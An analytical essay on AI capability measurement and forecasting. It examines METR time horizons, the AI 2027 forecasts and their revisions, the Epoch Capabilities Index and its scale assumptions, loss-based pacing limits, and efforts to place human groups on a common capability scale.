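Being able to do everything that people can do at all is a much stronger condition than doing everything as well as people do. An AI that performed exactly like METR's participants would match people at every task length, yet its 50% horizon would be 98 minutes. The LessWrong author makes the same point with the formula. The human-reliability horizon becomes infinite when the AI's slope equals the human slope, but the 50% horizon becomes infinite only when the AI's slope falls to zero, which would mean that longer tasks are no harder for it than short ones.

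The horizon could also stay finite however capable the AI becomes, because the AI might always have some chance of making a mistake it can't recover from. If that chance is one in a thousand per hour of work, the AI's 50% horizon is 693 hours. If the chance falls to one in ten thousand, the horizon is 6,930 hours, and it grows exponentially if the error rate falls exponentially. It becomes infinite only if unrecoverable mistakes stop altogether. Defenders of the meta-skills argument can reply that better systems catch more of their own mistakes, but an infinite horizon would require them to catch every mistake that would otherwise be unrecoverable.

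The argument rests on the premise that AGI will arrive, and implies that the trend must bend upwards before then, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that AGI is closer. Someone who thinks a one-month horizon is enough to transform the economy has no reason to expect that horizon sooner, because the bend may come after it is reached.

Past horizons give the argument little support. METR reports that an exponential fitted the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found even counts against the argument, because doublings got harder once models were past it. Neither result rules out faster-than-exponential growth later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) considers slightly faster-than-exponential growth plausible over two years and expects the effect to matter more in the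 longer term. It also doubts that horizons will mean very much once AI can do month-long tasks 80% of the time.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made the infinite-horizon argument widely known. It is a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding, then AI research, and soon surpasses people at everything. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland recalled lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's intuition that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, so the main thing left was to train it for those.

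One of the forecasts supporting the story used METR's trend to estimate when the horizon would be long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI at least as good at coding as the best people. The forecasters first had to decide how long that was, and their estimates differed widely. Nikola Jurkovic, a METR researcher, estimated six weeks of work on average, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two working years. Lifland's range extended to 1,200 years because he worried that METR's tasks might be so much easier than real work that an AI would need a horizon that long on them to handle a few months of real work.

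They also had to estimate how fast the horizon would double and how likely it was to grow faster than exponentially. Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, Jurkovic's was October 2027, and the average for three members of the forecasting company FutureSearch was January 2032.

A second method used RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. RE-Bench scores are similar to the human-normalised score, with the starting code counting as 0 and an expert's reference solution as 1. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, then added time for the remaining gaps between such an AI and a superhuman coder, such as the ability to work on large codebases. An error in the human scores would change the estimated date of matching the experts but not the added time, which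 was a matter of judgement and could not be checked against any human baseline.

In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, published a long attack on the forecast, aimed largely at the faster-than-exponential option. In that option each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. If the first takes $D$ months and each takes $r$ times as long as the last, then infinitely many doublings take

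$$D + Dr + Dr^2 + \dots = \frac{D}{1 - r} \text{ months}.$$

If the time horizon first doubles in five months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The formula for this date doesn't include the current horizon, so an AI that can do one-second tasks today and one that can do ten-hour tasks would both reach an infinite horizon in month 50. Titotal objected that a forecast supposedly built on METR's measurements should depend on them more than that, and that the assumed curve fit past horizons poorly when extended backwards.

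Both objections are sound. Lifland replies that he never based the assumption mainly on past data, which he agrees hardly distinguish the two kinds of growth. He finds the idea of meta-skills convincing and thinks it very unlikely that each doubling will remain as hard as the last. That position is coherent, but it means that the bend comes from the forecasters' judgement and not from METR's chart. Lifland has since conceded that his own median at the time, which was 2030 after allowing for mistakes in the model, now looks better than the model's December 2028.

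### One number, two decades

In December 2025, the group replaced the forecast with a new one, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new forecast puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, in significant part because it assumes that AI will speed up AI research less before then. The milestone is now an "automated coder", an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

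In the new model, horizons grow with effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for software improvements. The "doubling difficulty growth factor", $d$, sets how the effective compute needed for each doubling of the horizon compares with that needed for the last. If $d$ is 1, all doublings are equally hard, and steady growth in effective compute makes the horizon grow exponentially. If $d$ is below 1, doublings get easier and the horizon becomes infinite in finite time. If $d$ is above 1, they get harder.

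A simplified version in which effective compute grows steadily illustrates the effect. The horizon starts at one hour, and the first doubling takes four months. The table shows how many months it takes to reach three longer horizons.

| $d$ | One working year | 1,000 working years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 22 | 26 | 27 |
| 0.92 | 30 | 41 | 50 |
| 1 | 44 | 84 | never |
| 1.05 | 57 | 143 | never |

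In the top row, the forecast date barely changes whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one year or a thousand years. At a $d$ of 1, requiring the longer horizon delays the date by more than three years, and at 1.05 by more than seven. The forecasters know neither $d$ nor the required horizon, and uncertainty about the horizon matters more the higher $d$ is.

The full model is even more sensitive. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing $d$ alone can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This is probably partly because the group expects growth in computing power to slow, so any doublings left for the 2030s take longer. In the note, METR objects to such sensitivity and offers a model with eight parameters instead of 33. Kwa agrees there is a good argument for faster-than-exponential growth eventually,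 but says there is little data on how much faster.

A gap of two decades between two defensible values of $d$ is too wide for anyone to treat the model's median as a measurement.

### Forecasting without the horizon

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That cut makes his date about six months earlier if the doubling time stays at 4 months, and less if it shortens with each doubling.

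By August the forecasters had largely accepted the main criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. The forecasters don't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about how sharply the trend will bend. They added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up that company's programmers, and gave the second the most weight.

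If AI makes programmers $u$ times as fast, the simple version of that method assumes that $u - 1$ grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that $u$ is 2 today, that $u - 1$ doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a $u$ of 20. $u - 1$ therefore has to double 4.2 times to go from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

The current speed-up is uncertain too. A METR study suggested between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably an underestimate because enthusiastic AI users were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at about 4. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to autumn 2027, a much narrower range than 2028 to 2049.

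All three methods gave similar dates, which AI Futures Project found somewhat reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people chose the numbers for each method, and they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

The latest update, on 10 November, was prompted by METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, rather than by time horizons. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point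 where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

This large revision is based on one estimate with a wide range, and it conflicts with the group's earlier comparisons. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the story's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%.

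METR anticipated this kind of acceleration in its 2025 paper, which predicted that AI would take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons are now that long. Faster research makes horizons double more often even when each doubling is as hard as the last. If the trend steepens in 2027, the cause could be easier doublings, faster research or both, and a chart of horizons against release dates can't show which.

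## The Epoch Capabilities Index: an attempt at equal steps

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score without testing any people, whereas METR has to time people before it can score a system. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, estimates the score from the model's results on many benchmarks, using the kind of statistics that school testers use for growth scores. If the index has equal steps, a bend in its trend line means that AI progress has changed speed. The line bent upwards in 2024, and researchers disagree about whether a change in the models or in the tests caused this.

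### Joining the benchmarks

Any one benchmark separates models for only a short time. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a much easier test of common sense. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put models and benchmarks on one scale, using the formula

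$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's discrimination, or slope. This is the Rasch formula with a slope added and a whole benchmark in place of a single question.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so the two models are three units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart, because on a steep benchmark a small difference in capability makes a large difference in score.

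As on ForecastBench, models that took both tests make it possible to compare models that took only one. In this example both slopes are 1, and the scores in brackets are the formula's predictions for tests that a model did not take.

| | Easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 4) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | (2%) | 0 |
| Model 2 | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Model 3 | (99%) | 73% | 5 |

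Model 2 is two units above Model 1 on the easy benchmark, and Model 3 is three units above Model 2 on the hard one, so Model 3 is five units above Model 1.

The weak point is the hard benchmark's slope, which we can't determine from two models alone. If it were really 1.5, Model 3 would be only two units above Model 2. To estimate the slope, we need more models whose distances from each other we already know from other benchmarks. Ho and colleagues therefore left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted those scores.

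The calculation uses no human scores, so the index would be the same if the contractors and volunteers in the previous sections had been faster or less careful. A model's score does depend slightly on other AI models, because their results determine the difficulties and slopes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI of 154.0 in one release of Epoch AI's data and 153.1 in the September 2026 release, although the model had not changed.

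The zero and the unit are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Those two models were at 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit is about 24 ECI points. Because the zero is arbitrary, percentage differences between capabilities are meaningless. GPT-5's capability is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the ECI and 46% higher on the original scale.

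### What a point means

These are some of the models in Epoch AI's September release that had the highest score when they came out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no margin of error because they define the scale.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
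| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a given score, such as 162.5, means, and they suggest two ways to make sense of it. One is to measure in jumps between familiar models. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.05 of their units, and o1-mini is about half that far above GPT-4. This helps people who have used all three models, but it would be hard to say what a model two such jumps beyond GPT-5 could do.

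The other is to convert capability into METR's time horizon. Across the models that have both numbers, a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon has an $R^2$ of 0.85, and the fitted conversion is

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}.$$

For GPT-5 this gives a time horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's own estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes. An extra 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6. So steady growth on this index and exponential growth in time horizons are largely the same finding expressed on different scales.

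Neither conversion shows that the steps are equal. Gregory Lewis reports that Epoch's explanatory notes describe the ECI as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is. He says Epoch accepts in those notes that other things people care about, such as economic value, may not rise linearly with it.

### Trends, forecasts and cheaper training

Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They extended this trend for three years to project a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which they translated into a time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks).

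The forecast has held up so far. Starting from GPT-5's 150 and adding 0.55 units a year gives an ECI of about 161 for June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. This was a short test, and it began when the trend was well established. Ho and colleagues tried a harder test, using only the data available in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A straight line fitted to that data slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

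They also used the scale to estimate how much cheaper better methods have made training. Suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of the computing power $F$ used in training:

$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

A higher $b$ means more capability from the same computing power. To find $k$, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the models differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in capability should come from computing power alone. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among the best models of each period, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a fixed level of capability fell each year by a factor of

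$$e^{\,0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

The central estimate is less certain than it looks because $k$ is in the exponent. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a yearly saving of about fourfold, while using only the Llama 3.1 family gives about twentyfold. The full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

### Anthropic's index and the loss curve

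On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which compares this kind of index with a very different, absolute scale called pretraining loss. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, with lower values being better. It doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies set themselves limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

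Kaplan compares loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, gives the figures for OpenAI's models. The last column adds Epoch's values.

| Model | Loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

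Loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, and GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models. But o3 scored far higher than the others on both indices. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to RL. A limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Kaplan concludes that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis on its own for pacing (deliberately limiting how fast AI advances). According to 机器之心, he would keep loss as an early warning and add an index such as the ECI for fully trained models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. A company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, but to make a model look worse on the ECI, it would have to sell a worse model or lie about it.

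Anthropic's rate of progress also looks different on the two scales. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and AECI rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to 5.2, loss fell by 0.011 and AECI rose by 4.8. The second step was more than five times as large as the first in loss, but almost the same size in AECI.

The disagreement is just as large at OpenAI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's published losses, all measured on text from its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. 机器之心 adds that METR found no acceleration of that size in the ECI. The units of loss don't depend on the choice of benchmarks, but a steady fall in prediction error need not mean a steady rise in ability, so a sevenfold acceleration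 in loss is compatible with a much smaller acceleration in ability.

A more worrying problem for the ECI is its disagreement with the AECI, Anthropic's closely related index. The two are within two points of each other for the older models in the table, but Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on the ECI and 169.9 on the AECI. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, the gain was 20.7 points on Epoch's index, or 16 a year, and 29.4 points on Anthropic's, or 23 a year. Part of the gap may arise because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration. The rest presumably comes from which benchmarks each organization included, and there is no neutral way to choose them.

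The trend also depends on which models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, plots AECI with a recent trend of 29 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the chart with different selections of models. One version has a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and dprkay thinks it also fits the data quite well. With so few points, it is hard to tell a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace.

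### Are the steps equal?

The logistic curve $\sigma$ determines how large a gap in capability each pair of scores implies. Ho and colleagues chose it because benchmark scores usually follow some kind of S-curve as models improve, but the logistic is only one of many S-curves. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 12%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark.

| Assumed curve | First year's gain | Second year's gain | Progress |
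|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(1 + e^{-x})$, the logistic curve | 2.0 | 2.0 | steady |
| $1 - e^{-e^{x}}$ | 1.7 | 1.1 | slowing down |
| $e^{-e^{-x}}$ | 1.1 | 1.7 | speeding up |

All three curves climb smoothly from 0% to 100%. Only the first is symmetrical, and nothing about AI benchmarks requires symmetry.

The index has less of this problem than the example does, because a badly wrong curve would fit its dozens of overlapping benchmarks poorly. Even Lewis, a critic, considers the choice between reasonable curves a minor problem for the broad trend. He is more troubled by the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. It is hard to see why tests of chess puzzles, science questions and programming should all share one shape, and in Epoch's plots some look more S-shaped than others. If each benchmark may have any rising curve of its own, an approach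 psychometricians call Mokken scaling, the data determine only the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between them.

Even perfect data and a perfect fit would leave the intervals open. Frederic Lord, one of the founders of IRT, made the point about ability tests in his 1980 textbook. Replace capability with $S = e^{C}$ and difficulty with $T = e^{D}$, and the formula becomes

$$\text{score} = \frac{S^{\alpha}}{S^{\alpha} + T^{\alpha}}.$$

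Both versions predict exactly the same scores, so no benchmark result could favour one over the other. But a gain of 0.55 units a year in $C$ is growth of 73% a year in $S$, so the same fit can be described as either steady or exponential progress.

In the plain Rasch model, a good reason to prefer $C$ to $S$ is that equal gains in $C$ multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every question, as on the W scale. The ECI loses this property by letting slopes differ. A gain of 14 points, about a year's progress at the recent pace, raises a model's score from 50% to 64% on a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, and from 50% to 85% on one three times as steep. Epoch could try to assemble benchmarks that all have the same slope, which Lewis thinks would in principle produce a true interval scale. That scale would still measure success at answering benchmark questions, and gains on it need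 not be proportional to gains in mathematics or programming.

The psychologist Joel Michell has raised a more basic objection to his own field for decades. He argues that researchers need to test by experiment whether a trait such as intelligence has the structure of a quantity, so that one difference can be twice another. He says psychometricians mostly assume that it does when they choose a model, and then report the numbers as measurements.

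School testers faced this problem in practice when they tried to follow pupils across many grades. Eight-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds can't usefully take the same test, so testers give neighbouring grades some questions in common and use them to link the results, as Epoch does with benchmarks. The shape of the growth they measure depends on the method they use. On older scales, the gap between strong and weak pupils widened with age, but after American publishers switched to IRT around 1980, it narrowed with age on some of the new ones. School testers also had far more data than Epoch does. A large school test may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while the ECI has about 50 benchmarks, each counted as one very long question, and about 200 models, most of which were tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

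The index can still be useful for forecasting, where a scale can be judged by its predictions. A straight line through GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the ECI gives 158 for June 2026. If we convert both scores to $S$, draw the line there and convert back, we get 155. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, which was above both forecasts but closer to the one from the ordinary ECI. It makes sense to extrapolate on whichever scale has had the straightest trend, but a straight trend isn't evidence that capability itself grows by equal amounts.

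### The disputed speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. When it splits the data by type of model instead, it finds gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by about 40%, in October 2024.

The original paper's evidence was less decisive. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data where they knew whether progress had accelerated. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when there had been no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. They had decided to count only a doubling or more as a detection, and the real data fell just short, with a factor of 1.95.

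Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later made a more thorough check. It fitted eight curves, from a single straight line to one that becomes infinite on a finite date, to four measures of progress, and judged each curve by how well it predicted results not used to fit it. A single straight line did poorly on three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The finding held for several ways of choosing models, including one that stops frequent releases from looking like fast progress.

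Lewis suspects that a change in the tests could have produced much of this bend. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which are what reasoning models do best. He calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 on have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones.

A change in the mix of tests can create a bend in the index. Suppose models gain two units of general knowledge and two of reasoning one year, then one unit of knowledge and three of reasoning the next. An index that weights the two skills equally rises by two units in both years. If new benchmarks raise the weight of reasoning to three quarters in the second year, the index rises by 2.5 units that year, and progress seems to have sped up. Real models do differ in their skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted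 on coding and worse on a benchmark that uses images, while some of Google's models showed the reverse. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its influence on the index, although the questions are the same.

High discrimination distorts the index only if the fit misestimates the slopes. The fitting procedure penalises large values, which pulls steep slopes down. When Lewis removed the penalty, the newer benchmarks had about twice the discrimination of the older ones instead of 1.5 times. If the larger figure is right, the published index stretches gaps on the newer benchmarks by about a third relative to those on the older ones. That would turn a steady 8 points a year into roughly 11, which explains less than half of the rise from 8 to 15. The rest would have to come from the change in skills, curves of different shapes, or a real acceleration.

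Lewis argues that the same fault could run through both the ECI and METR's time horizons, so their agreement may be weaker support for a real change than it looks. About the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are single steps, and most of the rest need many steps in a row. A model whose success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95% goes from 35% to 60% on a ten-step task, because every step has to succeed. In log-odds, that is a gain of 0.75 on the single step and 1.02 on the longer task. Steady improvement would therefore appear to speed up as models moved on from the single-step tasks, and METR's raw scores do bend upwards at about that point. One could reply that people want AI to finish long tasks, so the larger gain is the one that counts.

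Progress on Epoch's fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but this doesn't settle the matter because both sides can explain it. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't been training for the test's format, which allows five attempts and no outside tools. It also warns that there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Lewis points out that WeirdML is a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination, so on his theory it shouldn't show acceleration. The mathematics index also fits his theory, because its one component from before 2024 has 30 to 40% lower discrimination than the later ones.

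The main critic calls his own case far from conclusive. He conceded a lot when asked how one might test it. He guessed that the speed-up would survive a different choice of curve, and he expected it to shrink only mildly if each model were scored only on benchmarks older than itself.

A comparison between companies is also evidence that the acceleration is not purely an artefact of the scale. In November 2026 the pseudonymous nostalgebraist separated the trend by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. In the September data, Anthropic's best models gained about 12 points a year from July 2023 to September 2025 and about 22 a year from then until June 2026. If the scale were stretched above a certain score, every company's progress should appear to speed up on reaching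 that score, but Anthropic's models passed through the same range in 2024 without an obvious acceleration. The comparison does less to rule out Lewis's point about the mix of skills, because new reasoning benchmarks would have favoured OpenAI, which had reasoning models first.

Some of the speed-up is probably real, at least at OpenAI. The factor of two is much less certain, because it depends on the slopes, the curve and which benchmarks people happened to write in 2024.

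### Conclusions that survive any change of scale

An order-preserving change of scale can stretch or squeeze any part of the ECI, as long as higher scores stay higher. The rankings stay the same, though they are still subject to the margins of error. Claude Fable 5 scores higher than GPT-5 on every such scale, but its interval overlaps so much with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 161.1, that the index can't reliably rank those two.

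Stretching the scale doesn't change time lags either, because they depend only on when one model matched another. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. The first model to pass that score was GPT-5.4 Pro in March, so Moonshot was about four months behind the frontier. Stretching also doesn't change a saving in computing power if it is measured by matching a new model with an older one of equal capability. The sixfold estimate is more sensitive to stretching, because it assumes that $k$ is the same at every level of the scale.

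Claims about gaps no longer hold, including the claim that the pace doubled in 2024. Forecasts that extend a straight line don't hold either, as the two answers for June 2026 showed.

Some claims about pace can be rescued by comparing two companies over the same stretch of the scale.

| Company | Lower stretch | Time taken | Upper stretch | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126.2 to 128.8 | 14 months | 128.8 to 150.0 | 15 months |
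| Anthropic | 119.5 to 130.0 | 11 months | 130.0 to 149.97 | 17 months |

In the lower range of scores, Anthropic made all the gains that OpenAI did and more, in less time, so it was faster on every scale. In the upper range, OpenAI was faster because it made all of Anthropic's gains in less time. No rescaling can therefore give both companies a constant speed. Either OpenAI sped up or Anthropic slowed down, and which one depends on the scale. The comparison in the lower range is less certain, because GPT-4's score alone is uncertain by about five points either way.

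## Adding human reference points to a common scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not show how AI models compare with people, because Epoch AI puts only models on it. One could work out where people would fall on the scale and mark that point. An error in the human score would then do much less damage than it does when researchers divide AI scores by a human score, as Atari researchers do.

Suppose the best system gets 40 questions right on a fixed test one year, 60 the next and 80 the year after. People average 80, so the best system has just matched them. Then someone retests people under better conditions and they average 100.

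| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right | 40 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Percentage of a human score of 80 | 50% | 75% | 100% | 25 points |
| Percentage of a human score of 100 | 40% | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

If we divide AI scores by the human score, the retest changes every AI result and the measured pace of progress. If we instead plot the number of right answers and draw a line at the human level, the retest only moves the line from 80 to 100. The systems reach that line a year later, but they still gain 20 right answers a year.

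Epoch AI found that reasoning models progressed at 14 ECI points a year. At that rate, setting a human marker 7 points too low would make parity appear six months early, but it would not change the measured rate of progress.

### People as entries in the index

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed groups of people on the index by treating each group as if it were a model. The lab collected published human scores on the benchmarks, grouped the people by expertise, and estimated each group's capability with Ho and colleagues' method, which links benchmarks through the test-takers they share.

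| Group | Some of the scores behind it | Capability | When the AI trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human (mostly crowd workers) | 34.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist (educated in another field) | 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, 40% on the hardest MATH problems | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 81.2% and 69.7% on GPQA Diamond | 2.54 | May 2025 |
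| Committee of domain experts | 35% on FrontierMath | 2.97 | no date given |
| Top performer | 90% on the hardest MATH problems | 4.53 | October 2027 |

On this scale Gemini 2.5 Pro is level with the domain experts, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the lab's data, is at 2.81.

The evidence for most groups is two to four scores. The generalists' 40% on MATH comes from one doctoral student in computer science, and the top performers' 90% from one three-time olympiad gold medallist. The committee's other score, 79.6% on a finance benchmark, is the rate at which human experts agreed with each other, not a test result. The studies also differed in incentives, time limits and tools. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting checklist in *Position* to address this problem.

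The two groups of experts who took GPQA Diamond both had PhD-level training, but one scored 81.2% and the other 69.7%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, that gap corresponds to about 0.3 units of capability, or between four and five months of AI progress at the pace implied by the lab's dates. The lab's 95% interval for parity with the top performers runs from May 2027 to March 2028, but it leaves out uncertainty about how good those performers are. If their true level were half a unit higher, parity would come seven months later, outside the interval.

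None of this has to affect the AI trend, but the lab changed the scale to fit people onto it. It removed eight benchmarks, including WinoGrande, which had set the scale's zero point, and used another test as the anchor. GPT-5's score rose from 2.65 to 2.81, and the lab's dates imply that the best models gain about 0.8 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the original paper. Some of that difference may just be a change of unit. It would be safer to estimate the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from AI results alone, hold them fixed, and only then place people on the scale.

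A reader objected that models can't have passed average people and experts, since both are still employable. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replied that real experts took these tests and did worse than the leading models, but that this doesn't mean models can do the experts' jobs. That seems right, though names like "Domain Expert" make it easy to conclude that they can.

### One axis for people and models

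The lab removed the eight benchmarks because they are easy for people and were hard for AI. With them included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which counted as difficult because models struggled with them, while experts had mostly taken science tests on which even they lost marks. The lab then filled in some of the missing scores by assuming that experts would get full marks wherever average people scored above 90%. This moved most of the expert groups back above the average human, whose rating still seemed too high.

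More data would help, but the index's formula would still give a more capable test-taker a higher expected score on every benchmark. Science and engineering graduates got 98% on the first ARC-AGI puzzles, while people with or pursuing PhDs in other fields got 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, which is worse than guessing. (The benchmark's makers had selected questions that such people tended to get wrong.) Many models have shown the opposite pattern, and no single number can put a person above a model on one test and below it on the other.

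A single scale works much better for comparing models with each other than for comparing them with humans. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them, so a model that does well on one usually does well on the others.

A follow-up in August 2026 estimated four abilities for each model and human group instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks on a computer, and older question-answering tests. Using four abilities predicted left-out scores far better than using one. But only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without further assumptions the data were consistent with more than one set of abilities. The follow-up therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, so its results can't be used as evidence for the order of those groups.

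Even then, the ten runs of the fit gave conflicting comparisons between models and people. In six runs, the best models had probably passed average people at abstract puzzles and would reach expert level in spring 2027. In the other four, the models had not yet reached the level of average people.

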